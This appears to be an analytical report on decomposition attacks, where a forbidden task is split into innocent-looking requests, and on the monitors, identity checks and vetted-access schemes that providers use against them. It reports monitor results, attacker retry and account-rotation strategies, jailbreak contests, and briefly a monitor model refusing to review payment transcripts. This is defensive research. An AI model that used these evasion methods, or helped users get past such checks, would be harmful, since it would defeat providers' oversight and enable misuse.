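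Suppose a service has a million users, 100 of whom are attackers, and the monitor performs equally well on them. It catches about 96 attackers and flags about 100,000 honest users, so only about one flagged user in 1,000 is an attacker. In general, the share of flagged users who are attackers is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of users who are attackers, $r$ is the share of attackers caught and $f$ is the share of honest users flagged. For half the flagged users to be attackers, $f$ would have to fall from one in ten to about one in 10,000. A threshold that strict would presumably also miss many more attackers.

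A second check helps a lot. If it clears 99% of the honest users and still flags 90% of the attackers, about 1,000 honest users and 86 attackers remain flagged, so roughly one flagged user in 13 is an attacker. This is presumably one reason OpenAI puts suspicious accounts through deeper review before restricting them. But the calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and a virologist's history may well look alarming to both.

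### Judging the answer as well as the questions

In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a *sequential monitor*, which reads a user's requests in order and judges whether they add up to a harmful task. It doesn't read the model's replies, and *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a serious limitation. The hobbyist's three questions may be harmless if the model answers in generalities, but enough to build a robot if it gives exact specifications.

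Their own monitor, TurnGate, reads the model's draft answer before the user sees it and either passes or blocks it. The aim is to block at the first turn where the user would have enough information,

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\},$$

where $x_t$ is the conversation including the draft answer, $g$ is the harmful goal, and $\text{Suff}$ equals 1 if a capable person could achieve $g$ with that information. Blocking later is useless, and blocking earlier risks interrupting honest people whose conversations begin the same way.

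The researchers generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on some of them. The training rewarded blocks at exactly $t^*$ and penalised early blocks, misses and blocks in benign dialogues. The table shows the percentage of test dialogues with each outcome.

| Monitor | Benign, blocked | Harmful, blocked at $t^*$ | Harmful, blocked earlier | Harmful, missed |
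|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
| Sequential, small model | 10.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 83.1 |
| Sequential, GPT-5.2 | 35.2 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| TurnGate | 16.6 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 |

TurnGate stopped about 82% of the harmful dialogues in time, but it also blocked one in six benign dialogues. The benign dialogues shared much of their technical vocabulary with the harmful ones, so TurnGate should block a smaller share of ordinary conversations.

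It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from reading the answers. Shen and colleagues also gave the answers to GPT-5.2 without any special training, and it missed 79% of the harmful dialogues, far more than when it judged only the questions. It also blocked fewer benign dialogues, so the two versions were not equally strict. Most of TurnGate's advantage may therefore come from its training, which transferred only partly to new subjects. A version trained on chemistry missed 50% of the harmful cybersecurity dialogues, compared with 21% for a version trained on cybersecurity.

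The researchers also ran TurnGate against an automated attacker that adapted its questions to the answers and blocks it received. The attacker succeeded on 26% of tasks after one round of five attempts, and on just under 68% after five rounds. A block ended the conversation but had no other consequence. A provider that counted blocks against an account could ban the user long before the 25th attempt, so these figures probably understate how well TurnGate could work as part of a per-user monitor.

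### Finding the related requests

A user may have thousands of past requests, and a monitor that reads all of them can become less accurate. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Paranoid Monitors*, using transcripts of AI agents making bank transfers. Once a transcript passed about 50,000 tokens, a standard monitor running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave nearly the same suspicion scores to malicious and benign behaviour.

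The solution was to separate record-keeping from judgment. One model extracts the relevant facts into a neutral ledger, and another reads only the ledger and assigns a score. For most of the violations tested, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points on a five-point scale.

In one of the violations, which closely resembles a decomposition attack, the agent avoids a ban on a large payment by making several smaller ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a standard monitor, refused to judge at least 80% of these transcripts, apparently because it treated the review as a request to help with money laundering. The neutral ledger avoided these refusals, but it sometimes made the payments look so ordinary that the second model gave them low scores.

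Another way to shorten the history is to search it. An ordinary search tool finds requests on the same topic, so it doesn't help much when one piece of a task concerns batteries and another concerns light sensors. In August 2026, Liao and colleagues trained a small search model to find requests that serve the same hidden aim. For each new request, it retrieves a few related ones from the provider's records, and a second model judges them together.

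With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the monitor flagged 52% of requests from harmful tasks when it retrieved one related request and 74% when it retrieved five. Giving the judge five requests known to come from the same task raised this only to 77%, so most of the remaining misses probably came from the judge's errors rather than from poor retrieval. About 91% of the requests the monitor flagged came from harmful tasks. But if half the test requests came from harmful tasks, the monitor also flagged about 7% of the benign ones, which would be far too many in ordinary traffic.

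The researchers also hid the pieces among 50,000 real user requests. The search model's first result came from the right task 95.7% of the time. When they added similar-looking requests from other tasks, this fell to 77.2%. Harmful pieces were the hardest to match. In the most difficult version, the five search models' first results were right for 51% to 62% of harmful pieces, compared with 88% to 96% of benign ones. This test covered only the search, so it doesn't show how many real users the full monitor would flag.

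*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does without user accounts and compares each request with every earlier request from anyone. It uses two encoders, which are models that turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. The first captures literal meaning, and if a request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate reuses the earlier decision. The second is trained to place pieces of the same malicious task close together, and TwinGate blocks a new request if it is close to any earlier one on this measure.

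In a simulated stream of traffic, TwinGate caught 77% of malicious tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. On average, it first blocked a malicious task at about the third piece of the task, after the attacker had received one or two answers. When TwinGate required two earlier matches instead of one, it caught 73% of malicious tasks, and the first block came almost one piece later.

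These rates can't be compared directly with TurnGate's, which are far worse but measure different things. TwinGate's 0.2% rate of wrongful blocks is per request, so someone who sends 20 requests a day would be wrongly blocked about every 25 days. A task also counts as caught if TwinGate blocks even one piece, which the attacker might be able to replace. When simulated attackers adapted to the monitor, 18% of attacks succeeded. A larger service would also store more requests, so each new request would be more likely to match one by accident.

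### A common yardstick

Each of these designs has its own test, so Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 agent transcripts in October 2026 and ran 17 versions of monitors on it. The benchmark covers split tasks and prompt injection, where a harmful instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email. The table shows results on split tasks for monitors all running on the same model, Gemma 4. "In time" means that the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task.

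| What the monitor judges | AUC | Caught (%) | In time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message alone | 0.904 | 78.4 | 33.4 |
| Whole history, for its overall aim | 0.960 | 95.6 | 16.6 |
| Whole history, for the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3 | 43.3 |
| Quotations extracted from the history | 0.953 | 93.2 | 49.5 |

Reading the whole history cut the share of missed tasks from about 22% to 4%. The monitor that saw only the current message still scored a surprisingly high AUC of 0.904, compared with Llama Guard's 0.60 on split biology questions. In these transcripts the agent sometimes takes openly harmful steps, such as sending an email to steal passwords, which a monitor can recognise without the history. The benchmark may therefore understate how much history matters when every step looks harmless.

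The last row resembles the ledger because one step selects the evidence and another judges it. Separating these steps barely changed how many tasks the monitor caught, but it gave the best timing of the four monitors. The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early, often in response to preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. An early alarm stops the attacker, but it also stops honest users who take the same first steps.

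Monitors also raised alarms about harm that never happened. In some transcripts, the agent refused at the first harmful step. Even monitors told to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most of the models tested. Such an alarm may still help a provider identify attackers, because the user did ask for something harmful, but it is less useful for deciding whether to block an answer.

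One model produced all of these transcripts and also simulated the agent's tools. Pramod and colleagues warn that a monitor that does well on the benchmark could still fail against someone deliberately trying to defeat it.

### What monitoring costs attackers and honest users

Stateful monitoring raises reduction cost mainly by making attackers retry, lose accounts, spend more time and risk an investigation. In the earlier six-piece example, assembly worked 60% of the time, so an attacker needed about 1.7 full runs per success. Suppose a monitor stops 80% of runs in time and the provider bans the account after each stopped run. A run then succeeds with probability $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, so the attacker needs about 8.3 runs per success and loses about 6.7 accounts. If each replacement account takes two hours to set up, that adds more than 13 hours of work to a task that previously took 20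 requests.

This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the attacker starts over after every ban instead of reusing the answers already collected. It also assumes that the provider can connect the requests, which is difficult if the attacker has several accounts.

Monitoring may also mean that splitting the task takes more skill, because the pieces have to look innocent as a set. It does not make assembly harder. It also does not help much when a reduction needs only one request to the guarded model, as in the programming experiment by Jones and colleagues, because there is no set of requests to judge.

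One burden on honest users is a loss of privacy. Most people's chatbot histories contain things they would not want a stranger to read, and a stateful monitor has to keep and search at least part of each history. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access and auditing among the problems a provider must solve before using their method, which they describe as a tool for monitoring and triage. A buffer of 30 prompts exposes less than a full history, but it contains the prompts that look worst out of context.

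The amount of computing required depends on the design. The buffer needs one additional model call per request. TwinGate's encoders are small, though its pipeline ran on four data-centre GPUs. A monitor that rereads the whole history at every message requires much more computing. Over 100 messages of equal length, it processes about 50 times as much text as a filter that reads each message once, unless it can reuse earlier work.

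Reading draft answers also causes delay. Sun and colleagues point out in their work on unlinkable identities that a monitor that waits for the answer must either make the user wait too or let through the first part, which it can't take back.

False alarms may be the hardest drawback of monitoring to reduce. Sun and colleagues allowed a policy to block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated requests. They tested ten monitoring policies, including an adapted TwinGate, against attackers whose accounts the provider could not link. Every policy either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks.

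## What happens when accounts cannot be linked

A monitor can evaluate requests together only if it can link them. If the robot hobbyist asks about batteries, motors and light sensors from three separate accounts, the provider has three records with one question in each.

Sun and colleagues distinguish a *linkable group* from an *access coalition*. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example because they share an account, a network route or a pattern of timing. An access coalition is the party that collects the answers. The two often differ, because one person may use many accounts and a whole laboratory may share one. Whether a forbidden task gets done depends on the access coalition, but the provider sees only the linkable groups.

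### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose three new accounts ask about a battery, a motor and a light sensor within an hour. The accounts could belong to three strangers or to one hobbyist. The wording, times and account details are the same in both cases, so any monitor makes the same decisions. If it allows all three answers, the hobbyist can build a robot, but none of the three strangers can.

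Extra analysis of the requests doesn't help, because draft answers, suspicion scores, summaries and the model's internal activity would also be the same in both worlds. A monitor that reads draft answers, such as TurnGate, may be better at recognising a piece of a forbidden task, but it can't identify who is collecting the pieces. It can still make an answer less useful, but honest people would get the less useful answer too.

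This argument doesn't show that the two worlds are equally likely. Three new accounts asking for matching pieces within an hour might be suspicious, and a provider could act on the odds. How much the odds help depends on how many honest people make the same requests in the same way.

### How many honest requests a provider must block

Sun and colleagues calculate the best result any monitor could achieve in the hardest case. Their ideal defender remembers every request and knows which piece each one supplies, but cannot tell an attacker's request from an honest one. The attacker gets one attempt at each piece.

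Suppose honest users make $c$ requests for a piece and the attacker makes one. If the defender blocks the attacker's request with probability $P$, it must block each honest request with the same probability, so it blocks $cP$ honest requests on average. The attacker needs every piece, so the defender can stop the task by blocking only the piece with the fewest honest requests. If honest users make $d_h$ requests for that piece of task $h$, stopping the task with probability $r$ means blocking at least $r d_h$ honest requests on average.

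Adding up over all the tasks gives $D = \sum_h d_h$. If the provider is willing to block $B$ honest requests on average, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee for every task is

$$\text{success} = \max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right).$$

The provider can achieve this by tossing a coin that comes up heads with probability $B/D$. On heads, the provider blocks every request for the least-requested piece of each task, and on tails it blocks nothing.

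For the experiment's 91 tasks, with one honest request for each piece, $D$ is 91. A provider that blocks 45.5 honest requests on average can halve the attacker's chance of success, and one that blocks 91 can stop every attack. The tasks have 365 pieces in total, so stopping every attack would mean refusing about a quarter of the honest requests.

For the full set of 11,393 matched benign requests, $D$ is 1,998, so complete protection requires blocking 17.5% of them. Blocking only 1%, or about 114, still leaves the attacker a 94% chance of success. A provider could protect just the quarter of tasks that need the fewest blocked requests by blocking 2.2%. Protection also requires fewer blocks when tasks share pieces, because one block can then disrupt several tasks. If tasks shared 80% of their pieces, complete protection would require blocking 13.4%.

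These percentages count only people who need the same help as an attacker. In one of Sun and colleagues' traffic mixtures, such requests made up 0.061% of benign traffic, so blocking a quarter of them would deny only about one benign request in 6,500. The researchers prefer the percentage of matched requests, because adding unrelated traffic makes the denial rate look smaller without helping anyone the provider blocks. That seems right when the pieces are everyday programming. For a short list of catastrophic tasks, a provider might reasonably accept blocking these benign requests.

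### When honest users are recognisable

A provider can protect against misuse while refusing far fewer honest requests if those requests come from accounts it already knows. Suppose a model shop asks about motors every week from the same account, and the provider blocks the first request about motors from each new account. The shop loses only its first answer, while an attacker who makes a single request from a new account gets no answer.

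In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tested, all the honest requests for a given piece came from one stable account. The ideal defender could then stop every first attempt by blocking about 0.8% of matched benign requests. When each honest user used a new account, the same protection required blocking 17.5%, even though the requests were identical.

Random arrangements were usually much less favourable. The researchers randomly assigned the honest requests to accounts in 800 ways, and let a defender that blocks new accounts refuse 1% of those requests. The median attack success rate was 80%, and 90% of the rates fell between 36% and 91%. Nobody outside the companies knows how closely a real service resembles any of these arrangements, since public data don't show which accounts belong to the same person.

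### What retries change

An attacker whose request fails can try again, perhaps from another account. If the service allows piece $i$ with probability $r_i$ on each try, and the attacker can make $R$ independent tries at each piece, the chance of collecting every piece is

$$\prod_i \left[1 - (1 - r_i)^R\right].$$

If the attacker needs four pieces and the service allows each one half the time, the attacker gets all four 6% of the time with one try per piece and 88% of the time with five. A monitor that looks strong on the first attempt may therefore give little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

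One well-guarded piece can greatly reduce the attacker's chance of getting all the pieces. If the service allows three of the pieces half the time but the fourth only 5% of the time, five tries at each piece yield all four about 21% of the time. To keep the chance at zero however often the attacker tries, the provider must always refuse at least one necessary piece. If the attacker's requests look like honest ones, the provider must then refuse everyone who asks for that piece.

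Attackers can also learn from each decision. In 3,072 simulated settings with one try per piece, an attacker who always asked in the same way had a median success rate of 47.2%. One who used a standard trial-and-error algorithm, and learned only whether each request got through, reached 99.4%. The provider learns much less from the same decisions, because it can't tell whether a blocked request came from an attacker or an honest user. The attacker does need practice, which took 2,048 decisions in the tests on new kinds of task, but the same practice could help with many later tasks.

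Sun and colleagues also prove that attack success approaches 100% with enough retries, even against the ideal defender, if that defender may block only a small fixed share of honest requests. In the favourable arrangement with stable accounts, a defender limited to blocking 1% of honest requests stopped every attack on the first try, but attacks succeeded 37% of the time with two tries and 92% with sixteen.

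But this result depends on how the provider counts the harm to honest users, who also retry when the service blocks them. If it counts every block, repeated blocks of the same person's request use up more of the 1% limit. If it instead counts the people who never get an answer, the best achievable success rate doesn't depend on the number of retries. On this measure, retries don't weaken a defender that refuses a piece consistently, but they do weaken real monitors, because a differently worded request can get a different decision.

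### The experiment

Sun and colleagues tested actual monitors using 91 programming tasks and 11,393 matched benign requests. They counted a benign request as matched only if its answer passed the same tests as the attacker's piece. They added 1.5 million ordinary requests from chat logs, question sites and search data. They rotated which of the equivalent requests belonged to the attacker, so a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising a particular wording.

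The ten policies were a baseline that blocked nothing, eight monitors that a provider could build, and a privileged monitor with exact information about which piece each request supplied. The researchers set the thresholds on one group of tasks and ran the main tests on others. The table shows results for six policies, with one attempt per piece. "Familiar" tasks resembled those used to develop the monitors, and "new" tasks came from unrelated families. All figures are percentages.

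| Policy | Attack success, familiar | Matched requests blocked, familiar | Attack success, new | Matched requests blocked, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Adapted TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
| Judge with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
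| Exact knowledge of pieces, one record for all users | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

Among the policies that blocked no more than 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of ordinary ones, the lowest attack success rate was 97.6% on familiar tasks and 99.0% on new ones. The running-summary monitor stopped almost every attack on new tasks, but it also refused about two-thirds of the honest people who needed the same help.

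The monitors could often detect that a request was part of a forbidden task, but not whether it came from an attacker. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the new tasks, they blocked attack requests a median of only 1.03 times as often as matched benign ones. When the monitor with exact knowledge kept a separate record for each account, attackers who used new accounts always succeeded. A reference policy given the identity of whoever was collecting the answers stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

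In a more favourable version of the test, two simple monitors held average first-attempt success to about 9% and zero, at settings that met both limits. Allowing one retry per piece raised both figures to about 99%.

These monitors also did little to raise the reduction cost. In the test with the most honest traffic, an undefended campaign took about 3.5 requests, each from a new account. Policies that met both limits left that number almost unchanged. The running-summary monitor raised it to 5.4 but blocked 16% of matched benign requests. Under that monitor 68% of the attacks succeeded, so each successful attack took roughly eight accounts on average.

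### How far the assumptions hold

Sun and colleagues made the attacker's requests indistinguishable from benign ones by design, so their experiment can't show whether the same would be true on a real service. Language models wrote the matched benign requests, and a single system wrote 98% of them. Real people ask follow-up questions and use their accounts for other things, which might help a provider tell them apart from attackers. Attackers could imitate some of this, but the effort would add to the reduction cost.

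The value of $D$ is also uncertain. The researchers kept only tasks where they could generate at least ten honest alternatives for every piece, and nobody measured how many people really ask for those pieces. With only one honest request for each attack request, the running-summary monitor held first-attempt success on new tasks to 40%, although five tries raised it to 84%. If no honest user needs a particular piece, the provider can block it without affecting matched users.

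The monitors were weaker than those a large company could run. Four of them used a language model with only 2 billion parameters, which was given at most the first 400 characters of each request. The honest requests were typically thousands of characters long, and almost all opened with background text that filled this window. The adapted TwinGate received less than 5% of a typical request. The table's results are therefore poor evidence of how well the best possible monitor would perform. The calculation for the ideal defender avoids this weakness because it assumes that the defender recognises every piece perfectly.

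All the tasks were synthetic programming tasks, and one provider's models produced all the answers in July 2026. The retry formula also assumes that a piece the service allows today stays allowed. A provider that noticed many new accounts could change its monitor, and the attacker would have to start learning again.

### Making new accounts expensive

The two-worlds argument fails if the provider has independent evidence about who owns the accounts. Without it, the provider can still make each new account harder to set up. In the earlier six-piece example, the attacker needed 12 requests on average to collect the pieces. If each request required its own account and each account took two hours to set up, the attacker would spend 24 hours on average, while an honest user would spend two hours once. This difference is valuable because most defences that add work for attackers add just as much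 for matched benign users.

OpenAI places a fairly direct burden of this kind on developers. According to a June 2026 news report in Chinese, Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, organisations must verify themselves with a physical identity document to use the company's advanced models through its programming interface. One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so someone with one document would need 990 days to verify 12 organisations. Verifying all 12 at once would take 12 documents, which would require accomplices or other people's papers and so make detection more likely and the consequences worse.

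Checks on ordinary users are more selective. Anthropic may prompt users to verify their identity when they use certain capabilities or during routine platform checks, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. The user needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that when the company updated its privacy policy in June 2026, a spokesperson described the new ID provision as a way for a small group of flagged users to appeal.

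Checking identity only when an account looks suspicious does little against a task split well across accounts, because an account that asks one ordinary question gives the provider no reason to flag it. Checking everyone at sign-up would raise the reduction cost much more, but millions of people would have to hand over documents to hinder a few attackers.

### Vetted access

OpenAI and Anthropic also reserve some of their models' help for people they have vetted. These are the main tiers for cybersecurity in late 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's overview of its Daybreak programme.

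| Tier | Who can apply | Requirements include |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, a description of the work, multi-factor sign-in |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Evidence of security testing work, background checks, organisation-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government |
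| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |

Biology is more restricted. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organisations, which must describe themselves and their proposed use. OpenAI's life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, became available worldwide in September 2026, but only to eligible organisations, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic blocks professional biology and drug development questions on its Fable models. It is working with the US government to build an access programme for life scientists and has enrolled the first participants.

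Vetted access lowers $D$ in the formula because it moves honest demand into accounts that the provider recognises. Suppose vetted users make 80% of the honest requests for the least-requested piece of each task, and the provider always answers those requests. $D$ for everyone else then falls from 1,998 to about 400. Blocking the same 114 honest requests now reduces the attack success rate to about 71%, compared with 94% without vetted access.

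Vetted access works only if the people who need a piece apply. A professional penetration tester has a good reason to apply, but someone with a single question about parsing a file doesn't. Anthropic tells users that they don't need its programme for everyday secure development, and many pieces of a split programming task look like that kind of work. Vetted access therefore probably protects specialised pieces more than ordinary ones.

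Attackers may also obtain a vetted account by lying, stealing one or working for an approved organisation. OpenAI's requirement for a physical key makes an individual's account harder to steal, but it doesn't prevent a dishonest owner from misusing the account. OpenAI doesn't expect its identification measures to prevent all misuse.

### Delays and control over outputs

Vetting also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. These waits slow down an attacker who needs many retries, but add little for one who can open several accounts at once, because the waiting periods overlap. For Defense Access, that attacker would wait two days in total rather than two days per account.

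Controlling what happens to the answers could be more effective, because a combiner needs to receive the pieces. Anthropic's rules for managed security services come close to this. An approved firm's staff may use Claude on a customer's behalf, but the customer may not prompt the model or see its raw output, and receives only finished work the staff have reviewed. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak users to resell access or pass it on to customers.

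A provider could go further and run code only inside a restricted environment, where it could see how the pieces fit together. The two-worlds argument would then no longer apply, because the provider would have evidence beyond the requests themselves. But this restriction would also rule out much ordinary use, since programmers usually want to use their code elsewhere. The provider has hardly any control over plain-text answers once the user has read them.

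### Objections about access and privacy

Some honest people can't pass these checks. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning organisations away, including the legal environment they work in and the risk that someone could compel them to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Independent researchers can't apply for the higher tiers at either company, even if they do the same work as an approved firm.

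Verification mistakes can be hard to correct. OpenAI acknowledged that a technical problem in its verification process had caused some Daybreak Blue users to lose access, and told them to apply again. One user wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on the company's forum, that they had held access for more than a month, then failed the new check, and that support staff couldn't restore their access. This is only one person's account, but OpenAI's help page confirms that support staff cannot override a verification decision.

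The privacy objection is that identity checks create large collections of sensitive documents. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the ID images and selfies for Anthropic. Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal, and promises not to train its models on them. SC Media noted that users had already criticised Persona's data retention policies. Privacy advocates have objected more generally to AI companies requiring identity data from millions of people for access, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. Anthropic's vetted security users must usually also let it retain their data, which may be a problem for firms with confidential work.

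Cryptography could ease part of this problem. *STAR* (2026) proposes a system that limits how often each registered user can use a service without letting the service tell which requests came from the same person. If the limit is $K$ requests per period, an attacker with $N$ registrations can make at most $KN$ requests in that period. The system would restrict attackers who rely on thousands of retries, but it would also hide the links between requests that a stateful monitor needs. An attacker who needs only a dozen requests would stay well below any limit that ordinary users could tolerate.

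## Which harms resist cheap reduction

A dozen permitted answers may be enough for one forbidden task and almost useless for another. The difference seems to depend more on the work involved than on the kind of harm: whether honest people want the same answers, how many steps have to go right, whether someone has to do part of it by hand, and how much expertise it takes to put the answers together.

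### A necessary piece that few honest users want

Suppose the hobbyist's robot needed a part that has no other use. The provider could refuse every question about that part without turning anyone else away, and opening new accounts wouldn't help the hobbyist. Sun and colleagues calculated that a provider that can't link accounts can stop a task with the fewest refusals to honest users by refusing every request for the piece they request least.

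Their data are weak evidence of how common such tasks are. Stopping the quarter of their 91 tasks that are easiest to stop would mean blocking about 11 honest requests per task, and stopping the others would mean blocking about 26 per task. This range is narrow partly because every piece of a task needed at least ten honest requests written by models, a rule that removed 171 of the 262 tasks that had passed screening. Some of those may have had a piece that hardly anyone wants, or the models may have had trouble writing ten working versions. Real demand must vary far more, since many people ask how to read a file and almost nobody asks certain specialised questions.

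Blocking a rare piece disrupts few legitimate uses only if the filter can tell it apart from similar harmless questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested filters that Anthropic had trained to block information about chemical weapons. The filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam set, but 26% of those in a graduate-level set. Larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection. Blocking specialised pieces may therefore affect very few people overall while making the model much less useful to chemists.

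The piece must also be one the attacker can't do without. Suppose the robot can follow either a line of tape, using a light sensor, or a buried wire, using a magnetic one. If the provider refuses questions about light sensors, the attacker can still build the second design. Sun and colleagues show that a provider has to block at least one piece of every working combination. This is easy if all the combinations share a piece, such as the motor, and hard if they don't. A provider that has never thought of the buried wire won't know it needs to block anything else. If the attacker can find the piece in a textbook or get it from a local model, refusing to supply it achieves nothing.

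### Long chains of steps

An attacker attempting a task with 50 steps can fail at any of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which success requires completing every step. They assume a 95% chance of completing a step with an answer as detailed as an unguarded model's, a 50% chance with half the detail, and a 5% chance with less than half.

To estimate what attackers could get past the safeguards, they used the best result from a contest in which people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to jailbreak a prototype. The model gives the attacker a fully detailed answer 60% of the time and half the detail the other 40%, so the 5% case never arises. This is fairly generous to the attacker, because it treats everyone as being as good as the best of more than a hundred participants. The chance of completing a step is then

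$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77.$$

The gap between 0.77 and 0.95 looks modest for one step but grows quickly as the steps multiply.

| Steps | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 21% | 3.5-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 8-fold |
| 20 | 36% | 0.5% | 67-fold |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |

For 50 steps, Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold. Their figure is probably higher than the one in the table because a few attackers happen to get detailed answers on most steps, which raises the average. The model concerns jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies to a task reduction if the permitted answers are vaguer than the forbidden ones.

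The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. If half the detail gave an 80% chance per step instead of 50%, the 36,000-fold reduction would fall to 26-fold. If detail mattered on only five of the 50 steps, the reduction would be about threefold. Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration and acknowledge that real steps vary in difficulty.

Retries weaken the effect even more. Suppose an attacker notices each failure and can try every step up to three times, with an independent chance of success each time. The chance of completing all 50 steps is then 54% with safeguards and 99% without, less than a twofold difference. If repeating a question that got a vague answer always gets another vague answer, the difference is about 13-fold.

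The effect on reduction cost is just as large. If each step has a 0.77 chance of success, an attacker who can tell at once that a step has failed needs about 65 step attempts to finish all 50 steps, compared with about 24 million for one who finds out only at the end and then starts again.

Steps may also succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting detailed answers to every question and a 40% chance of getting no detailed answers at all. The chance of finishing 50 steps is then 4.6%, compared with 7.7% without safeguards, so the safeguards hardly help. A universal jailbreak has roughly this effect. Nobody found one for the prototype in the contest, but participants in an Anthropic bounty eventually found one for the company's first classifiers. The pieces of a decomposition attack could also succeed or fail together, because a splitter who understands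 the subject may get useful answers to most of them, while one who doesn't may get hardly any.

Long chains therefore protect best when mistakes are hard to notice or failed steps are slow to repeat. A programmer can rerun a failed test in seconds, but a mistake in a laboratory may take days to show.

### Work that someone has to do by hand

The best evidence on laboratory work is Hong and colleagues' randomised trial comparing novices with and without AI. When they published it in February 2026, the few other public tests of AI help in a laboratory had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

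Most participants were undergraduates. They worked for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training, but nobody taught them how to do the work, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

Very few people in either group finished the core sequence. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, one of the individual tasks, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times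 as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models' safety classifiers were off, so safeguards probably don't explain why the benefit was so small. Someone limited to permitted requests would presumably have gained even less from the same models. So for a novice in mid-2025, the reduction cost of this kind of work was high almost regardless of what the provider refused.

Written tests had suggested a much larger benefit. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). On computer-based biology tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. In the laboratory, both groups named YouTube as their most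 helpful resource, and people who used AI more were not significantly better at growing cells. One explanation is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing or watching and is hard to convey in text.

A later analysis suggests that tacit knowledge was only part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) compared the AI group's transcripts with their laboratory notebooks for a DNA assembly task. In the original analysis, 56 people requested the right materials and only 12 succeeded, so most of the failures seemed to come from poor technique. But many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked.

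The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore as high as 41%, about twice the rate in the original figures. If all 60 people who requested materials had had such a plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at the practical work. Still, much of what looked like a lack of skill was the result of bad advice about a step that needed only a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older models did much worse on poorly written questions.

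Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. This is the judgment of scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not a measurement. The trial partly supports it. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. However, the later tasks were much harder than expected, and nobody has repeated the trial with current models.

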